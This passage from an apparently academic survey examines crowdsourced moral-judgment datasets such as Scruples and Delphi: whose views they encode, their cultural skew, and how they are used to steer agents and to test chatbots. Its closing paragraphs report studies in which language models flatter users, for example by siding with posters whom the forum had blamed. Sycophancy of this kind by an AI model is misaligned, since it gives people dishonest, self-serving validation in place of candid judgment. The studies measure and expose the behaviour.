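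Talat and colleagues state the first step too strongly. They write that providing ethical judgments is normative "regardless of context", but an anthropologist can write "it is wrong to eat pork" in a list of a community's rules without telling readers to avoid pork. Delphi's context, however, did little to show that its answers were descriptive, since it was named after an oracle and its answers did not indicate whose opinion they predicted. The weaker claim that many users would take such answers as moral advice is more plausible, and it is enough for the rest of the argument.

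The philosophers Colin Allen, who co-wrote *Moral Machines*, and Brett Karlan made a similar point in a Carnegie Council article. Delphi labeled spending $15 on Christmas presents for one's children "reasonable" and spending $15 million "okay". Users soon got it to produce racist and sexist statements, and within days the website had a disclaimer. Allen and Karlan feared that ordinary visitors, who were not trying to provoke errors, would be less likely to notice Delphi's flaws and more likely to treat it as an authority. They also complained that the 2021 preprint rejected top-down approaches without mentioning two decades of scholarship on why neither top-down nor bottom-up approaches are enough alone.

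The later versions answer that complaint. They cite *Moral Machines*, accept that a mixture is necessary, and include the philosopher Regina Rini as an author.

### The Delphi team's replies

In 2022 Jiang and colleagues added a section on counterarguments, which partly answers the preprint by Talat and colleagues. Their main reply compares Delphi to the World Values Survey, which has recorded people's moral views in many countries since 1981. The survey reports the most common opinions without endorsing them, and they say Delphi's outputs can be read the same way. Treating those outputs as binding would require a further argument, which Jiang and colleagues do not offer.

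The survey comparison would suit Scruples better than Delphi. A survey reports what percentage of people in a given country gave each answer, so a reader in the minority can see that the minority exists. Delphi's answer "it's wrong" includes neither a percentage nor a population.

Jiang and colleagues also maintain that one can report common moral beliefs without influencing anyone's own. This is possible but not guaranteed. In the 2026 experiment on Reddit dilemmas, seeing the forum's votes weakened some people's judgments, which shows that an accurate description can move opinion towards the majority. The same objection would apply to publishing opinion polls, so the experiment does not show that predictions prescribe.

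Jiang and colleagues also answer the argument in *A Word on Machine Ethics* that conflicting judgments are fine as a description but cannot yield a coherent moral system. They say that moral philosophy normally begins with conflicting intuitions and works towards consistent principles. This is true of philosophy, but they concede that Delphi does not resolve conflicts in the way philosophers require.

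They also mention an argument that people who believe in objective moral truth could make. When many people guess the number of marbles in a jar, the average is often close, so perhaps averaging moral judgments also approaches the truth. They don't endorse this argument, and it is hard to reconcile with their own account of bias. Averaging cancels errors that point in different directions, but it doesn't remove a shared prejudice, which is their reason for wanting top-down correction.

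They have less to offer on responsibility. They support regulation and write that people, not algorithms, should decide when to apply Delphi's moral sense. In 2025 Jiang and colleagues add that Delphi is not ready to guide everyday ethical decisions, and they leave theorists and society to debate whether a successor should. These statements leave unclear who would be responsible for a bad verdict.

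Parts of the Norm Bank are also less descriptive than the replies suggest. For 144,000 of its examples, crowdworkers received a norm and wrote one action that follows it and one that breaks it. The team labeled these actions good and bad, so the labels reflect the writing instructions rather than anyone's reaction to the actions. Another 28,242 examples come from social media posts that annotators had checked for offensive or lewd content. The team turned these into judgments that posting such things is bad, and included them to counteract racism and sexism, which is a worthy but prescriptive aim.

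One of the tests also applied a prescriptive standard. Jiang and colleagues combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 groups of people, in statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". They counted an error whenever Delphi's output disagreed with a statement, which happened in 1.3% of cases. When they changed "have" to "should have", the figure fell to 0.2%. A strictly descriptive model should predict that people deny a group a right wherever they do deny it, but this test would count that prediction as an error. In 2022 they acknowledged using prescriptive standards for evaluation, and noted that the Declaration excludes the opinions of anyone who supports slavery.

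### How far the critique reaches Scruples

Talat and colleagues mention Scruples only as a source of Delphi's data. Their claim that giving moral verdicts prescribes them has little force against the Scruples models. A forecast that 40% of a forum would blame someone for not texting back is a claim about the forum that could be checked by asking more members. It does not imply that the majority is right, and it shows that some members disagree. The objection would fully apply if a developer kept only the most likely verdict and displayed it as "you are in the wrong".

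The point about moral change applies in a weaker form. A model trained on the Anecdotes will go out of date, as an old poll does. This is harmless as long as people treat the forecast as dated evidence, but it would do damage if an organization used the model for years to decide which behavior to allow. The problem of responsibility would then also return, because the people affected could not question the voters.

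The demand for comparison with established methods is harder for Scruples to meet. Its voters chose to join the forum and chose which stories to judge, so they are not a representative sample even of the forum's members. Lourie and his co-authors tested their models on more votes of the same kind and did not check the models against a survey.

Scruples also depends on value judgments, as any such dataset must, most clearly in its choice of questions. It asks who was in the wrong, though it could have asked what the people in the story should do next or whether they owe each other an apology. For the Dilemmas, workers had to call one of two actions less ethical, even when the choice was between putting parsley on a roommate's eggs and asking for quiet in a library. If workers could have answered "neither", many might have done so, and the data would then record two harmless acts instead of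 a moral ranking.

Given the forum, the question and the possible answers, how people vote is a matter of fact that a model can predict well or badly. A different question would have produced different facts about the same people, but these choices do not make the forecasts false.

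## Whose judgments were learned, and what they contribute to alignment, 2022 to 2026

A model that forecasts a forum's votes describes the people who vote there. Scruples records its forum's votes only as totals, so evidence about the voters comes from other studies of that forum.

### The voters and the crowdworkers

In August 2019, four months after the period the Anecdotes cover, a journalist surveyed more than 15,000 of the forum's users with the moderators' help. The results appeared in VICE's *On Reddit's 'Am I the Asshole?' This Is Who Decides*. About 68% of respondents were in North America and 22% in Europe, and over 80% were white. 77% were between 18 and 34, and 3.4% were 45 or older. Three quarters placed themselves left of center, and about two thirds were atheists or agnostics. On a questionnaire about moral foundations, they gave the most weight to harm and fairness and the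 least to purity.

The respondents were volunteers, and just over half had never posted or commented, so the survey describes readers better than voters. The two groups may differ, because respondents who cared more about loyalty, authority and purity were more likely to say they enjoyed passing judgment in public. This is only a simple correlation.

Women made up 63% of the sample, and later evidence also suggests a female majority. Hou, Daumé and Rudinger (2026), in *Intergroup Bias Predicts Expressions of Social Judgment and Empathy*, identified 105,376 users who had stated their gender and age in their posts, and 69% were women. Women also wrote 81% of the 126,716 comments in the analysis. The method misses the roughly 70% of the forum's users who comment but never post a story.

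Commenters were 3.2 percentage points more likely to clear a poster of their own gender, and 5.4 points more likely when the other person in the dispute was of the opposite gender. Both effects are small. If women wrote half of the comments instead of 81%, the 3.2-point effect would change the average verdict on a woman's story by only about one point. The shortage of older, religious and conservative voters could matter more, but it is hard to measure in a forum with so few of them.

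Even less is known about the crowdworkers who labeled the Dilemmas. The Scruples paper says only that they came from Mechanical Turk. Studies of the site's American workers have found them younger, poorer, better educated, more often white and more liberal than the US population. Lourie and colleagues also screened their workers with a program that scores people's reliability by how well they agree with one another. This removes people who click at random, but it could also remove careful people with unusual moral views, which would make the Dilemmas look less divisive than they are.

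### Delphi's answers to moral questionnaires

If Delphi learned from people like these, its answers should resemble theirs. Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022), in *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, tested this with three questionnaires that psychologists use to study moral views. Delphi could not answer on a scale from "never" to "always", so they turned each statement into several differently worded prompts and averaged the outputs.

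The first questionnaire distinguishes three grounds for moral judgment: autonomy (personal rights and freedoms), community and divinity. Delphi scored highest on autonomy. On the moral foundations questionnaire, it ranked care and fairness above authority, purity and loyalty. On the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, it agreed with every statement that everyone's welfare counts equally, but with none that allowed harming someone for the greater good. Earlier research associates most of these answers with young, educated, liberal Americans.

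The match is suggestive, but Fraser and colleagues compared Delphi with published findings about such groups, because nobody had given the questionnaires to the annotators. Some of the results also don't fit. People whose ethics center on autonomy tend not to condemn acts that are disgusting but harmless, such as a family eating its dog after a car has killed it. Delphi condemned all five stories of this kind. It also called 11 of 16 merely odd acts wrong, including putting ketchup on a Caesar salad. Human respondents had rated such acts 0.2 on average on a wrongness scale from 0 to 4. These look like mistakes about what people think, and liberal annotators are unlikely to have caused them.

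Delphi's answers also depended on its developers' revisions. An early version responded to "aborting a baby" with "It's murder", and version 1.0.4 with "It's acceptable", though American opinion did not reverse in the months between them. In a 2021 poll, 59% of Americans thought abortion should be legal in all or most cases and 39% thought it should be illegal, so either answer leaves out a large group.

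### A comparison across countries

A more direct way to look for cultural skew is to ask people elsewhere about the same actions. *NLPositionality* (Santy, Liang and colleagues, 2023) did this with volunteers from a website where people join studies to see how their answers compare with others'. Le Bras, who co-wrote Scruples and Delphi, also co-wrote this paper. For the part on social norms, 612 volunteers judged 300 examples from Social Chemistry, the source of most of Delphi's training data. The team calculated how strongly each group's average judgments correlated with the dataset's labels and with the outputs of Delphi and GPT-4. A correlation of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 means no relationship.

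| Where participants had lived longest | Judgments | Social Chemistry | Delphi | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English-speaking countries | 8,289 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| Confucian countries | 528 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| Baltic countries | 140 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Protestant Europe | 706 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| African and Islamic countries | 316 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Latin America | 281 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.47 |

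Santy and colleagues conclude that the datasets and models they studied align best with Western, white, college-educated and younger people. "Western" does not quite describe the pattern in this table, because participants from Confucian countries matched Social Chemistry almost as well as English speakers did, and better than participants from Protestant Europe. Delphi's skew is weaker than the dataset's, but this is not much of an improvement, because Delphi matched every group in the table less well than Social Chemistry did. The drop was larger for English speakers than for Latin Americans.

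The sizes of the groups also distort the comparison. English speakers supplied about 28 judgments per example and Latin Americans about one. An average of 28 opinions is much steadier than a single one, and random variation lowers a correlation, so some of the gap would appear even if the two populations agreed completely. Group size probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since the Baltic group was even smaller and matched well. The skew is likely real, but the study can't measure its size precisely.

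### How the skew spreads, and whether anyone has started elsewhere

Researchers often build new datasets from old ones, and the new ones can inherit the skew. Clausen, Kutuzov and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Moral Judgment by Large Language Models*, surveyed 45 datasets for testing the moral judgment of language models. They write that the vast majority derive from ETHICS, Scruples and Social Chemistry, but their table supports a weaker claim. It lists 27 datasets as related by descent, including those three, and 18 as independent. Some of the 27 used older material only as examples for writing new items.

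A dataset can inherit situations from another without inheriting its judgments. *Social Chemistry 101* (2020) took 30,000 situations from the Reddit data that Lourie and colleagues had collected, but none of the votes. The situations reflect what the forum's users thought worth arguing about, such as "banning my ex from my Spotify account", while the judgments come from crowdworkers. Translated datasets can also keep a cultural skew. MMLU, a general test of language models' knowledge, includes moral questions derived from ETHICS. OpenAI had people translate it into other languages, and those questions still ask about moral standards in the United States in 2020.

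Clausen and colleagues also describe Reddit's users as mostly young men in North America. That may be true of Reddit as a whole, but both studies of this forum's users found more women than men.

Defenders of the descriptive approach can reply that the skew comes from the choice of community, and that anyone can repeat the procedure with another one. In principle this is correct, and it is a real advantage over a system with one fixed set of principles. The reply is less convincing in practice, because the attempts so far have mostly been partial:

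- For EMoTES-3K, bilingual Filipino students helped to write scenarios in English and Tagalog, which supplement material from ETHICS.
- CMoralEval and Flames are Chinese datasets that their creators made from scratch. CMoralEval, however, takes its idea of morality from Confucianism and from the Chinese Communist Party's concept of civic morality, so it partly reflects official doctrine.
- HistoiresMorales is a French version of an American dataset. Its creators translated it automatically and checked only a small part by hand for cultural fit.
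- UniMoral has annotators for each of its languages, but its scenarios come partly from Reddit and partly from language models.

As Clausen and colleagues describe them, none of these combines people's own disputes in another society with a record of how their community divided over them, as the Anecdotes did for one English-speaking forum. One obstacle is that the Anecdotes were cheap to collect only because the forum's members already wrote up their quarrels and voted with standard abbreviations. For most communities, researchers would have to find people who do both, or pay people to do so.

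Smaller groups within the same forum are easier to study. For *Unifying Data Perspectivism and Personalization* (2022), researchers collected the individual comments on the posts in Scruples, along with their authors and verdicts, which makes it possible to study how particular people judge. Earlier work had found that the forums where someone has previously posted help predict their verdicts. But better predictions for more groups would not settle which group's norms should apply when, say, a Filipino employee and an American manager ask the same chatbot about their dispute.

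### Where people split

Even for this one forum, a model's answers may not reflect how much people disagree. Distributional alignment is the match between the spread of a model's answers and the spread of human answers. Giuseppe Russo and three colleagues measured it in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, using 1,618 dilemmas that members posted between July and December 2024.

To prevent models from recalling the original threads, the team had GPT-4o-mini retell each story without the forum's style. They kept only the 7.2% of stories that the same model never recognized as coming from the forum. These stories had 51,776 human verdicts, an average of 32 each, which the team sorted into "acceptable" and "unacceptable". They asked each model about a story as many times as people had judged it, and compared the model's share of "acceptable" answers with the human share.

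The ten models included OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, o1 and o3-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3 and 3.5. They date from 2024 and early 2025, so the results do not describe current systems. OpenAI's models came closest to people's judgments, with an average gap of about 0.25. If 60% of people found an act acceptable, a gap of that size would mean that the model called it acceptable in either 85% or 35% of its answers. A panel that combined different models had a gap of 0.22. Telling a model to answer as a forum member of a particular age and gender did not help.

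A program that ignored the story and tossed a coin would also have had an average gap of about 0.25, because the dilemmas were spread almost evenly from near-even splits to near-unanimity, which made the average majority about 75%. But its errors would have been in different places. The models did well where people nearly all agreed. Where people were most divided, the gap rose to about 0.34 for OpenAI's models, because they tended to give the same verdict repeatedly, usually "acceptable".

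These results suggest what answers users would get if they asked such a model for moral advice, but they do not show that the models were unable to predict the split. The standard prompt called for an impartial evaluation of the main actor's behavior, whereas Lourie and colleagues trained their models to predict the votes. A model might be able to predict that a story will divide people and still give the same verdict every time, as a person with a firm opinion would.

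Russo and colleagues also compared the reasons behind the verdicts. They used a language model to extract the values from each explanation and grouped the 3,783 resulting phrases into 60 values. The models' ten most common values made up 81.6% of their mentions, while people's ten most common made up 35.2% of theirs. Autonomy accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's. The two top-ten lists shared nine values, so the models mostly relied on common human reasons and left out the rarer ones. Part of this difference is expected because the human explanations came from many people, while each model is a single system.

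To narrow the gap, the team prompted the model to judge each story with a few values in mind. For each answer, they drew these values at random, in proportion to how often people mentioned them when discussing that topic. The average gap fell from the panel's 22 percentage points to 8, and the share of the ten most common values fell to 51.3%. Profiles built from the six broad categories of moral foundations theory did not improve the results.

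On the most divisive dilemmas, the gap reportedly fell from 31 points to 5. That is surprisingly small, because with 32 answers per story, even a program with exactly the right probabilities would miss an even split by about 7 points on average by chance. The result is plausible only if the divisive stories had at least twice the average number of comments. The value profiles also came from comments in the same dataset, so the experiment doesn't show that the method would work for a community whose reasons nobody has collected.

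Even an accurate vote split doesn't show how strongly each side feels. Chen and colleagues studied 135 dilemmas from the forum and found that when the minority was small, it was usually less certain than the majority. When the vote was nearly even, either side could be the more certain one, so two stories with the same 55 to 45 vote can represent quite different disagreements.

### From predicting judgments to acting on them

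Suppose a model correctly predicts that 70% of people think an action is right and 30% think it is wrong. Fraser and colleagues ask whether this prediction determines how a machine should act. They mention a large online experiment about self-driving cars, in which most participants preferred that a car hit overweight people rather than athletes. That preference is a finding of descriptive ethics, but hardly anyone would want to program it into a car. A developer who uses predicted judgments to control a machine has to decide which ones to follow and how.

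Ammanabrolu, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives*, made such a decision when they used Delphi to steer a program through 25 text adventure games. The games often reward bad behavior. In *Zork*, a player gains points by breaking into a house and stealing things. The method, called GALAD, works as follows:

1. The team collected transcripts of other text games, with the situation and the player's action at each step.
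2. Delphi estimated the probability that each action was bad in its situation.
3. A small language model learned from the transcripts to suggest actions. The more likely an action was to be bad, the less weight it had in training.
4. A second program learned by trial and error which of the suggested actions earned the most points.

The decision to discourage whatever Delphi labels bad enters in the third step, and it is the team's own. Delphi supplies only the labels.

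GALAD had an average harm score of 1.26, 15% lower than the 1.48 of the least harmful earlier program. The paper's headline figure of 25% matches the reduction in harm relative to progress through the game. GALAD also progressed slightly further than the other programs, although it completed only 3.8% of a game on average. When the team reversed the training to favor actions that Delphi rated poorly, the program caused more harm and made less progress.

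This is reasonable evidence that predicted judgments can make a simple agent less harmful, though a version with direct access to the games' own harm labels did much better, scoring 0.45. Those labels are debatable too, since crowdworkers who judged 210 of the labeled moments in context agreed with them about whether the action was good or bad only 67% of the time. Ammanabrolu and colleagues acknowledge that both Delphi's data and the games lean heavily toward Western norms, and they warn against treating the values as universal. The approach suits burglary and assault better than actions people disagree about, especially since Delphi had dropped the method Scruples used to distinguish disagreement within a community from the model's uncertainty.

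Crowd judgments are also now used to test chatbots for flattery, which researchers call sycophancy. *ELEPHANT* (2025) introduced several measures of it, including one that uses posts from the same Reddit forum. When the forum had blamed the person who wrote the post, eight language models took that person's side in 42% of cases on average, with a range of 18% to 65%. For *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), researchers gave 11 models 2,000 posts whose official verdict was "You're the Asshole" and counted how often the models explicitly endorsed what the person had done. They also found widespread flattery.

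Such tests use the forum's verdict as a standard, so they are no longer purely descriptive. A chatbot that disagrees with the forum loses marks even if it has good reasons. This matters little when nearly everyone blames the poster, but the official verdict comes from the highest-scored comment and can hide disagreement in the thread. Some of the apparent flattery may also be general leniency, since the models that Russo and colleagues tested tended to answer "acceptable" on divisive stories even though the prompt asked them to be impartial.

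A related measure avoids most of these problems by checking whether a chatbot sides with the user whichever side of a conflict the user is on. A chatbot that tells both people in a quarrel that they are right is inconsistent whatever the forum's members think, so their age, politics and nationality don't affect the result. The measure is one of four in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026), which compares chatbots' consumer apps with the interfaces that software developers use. Most tests use the developer interfaces, but the amount of flattery differs between the two, so those tests may misrepresent what ordinary users hear when they ask whether they were in the wrong.
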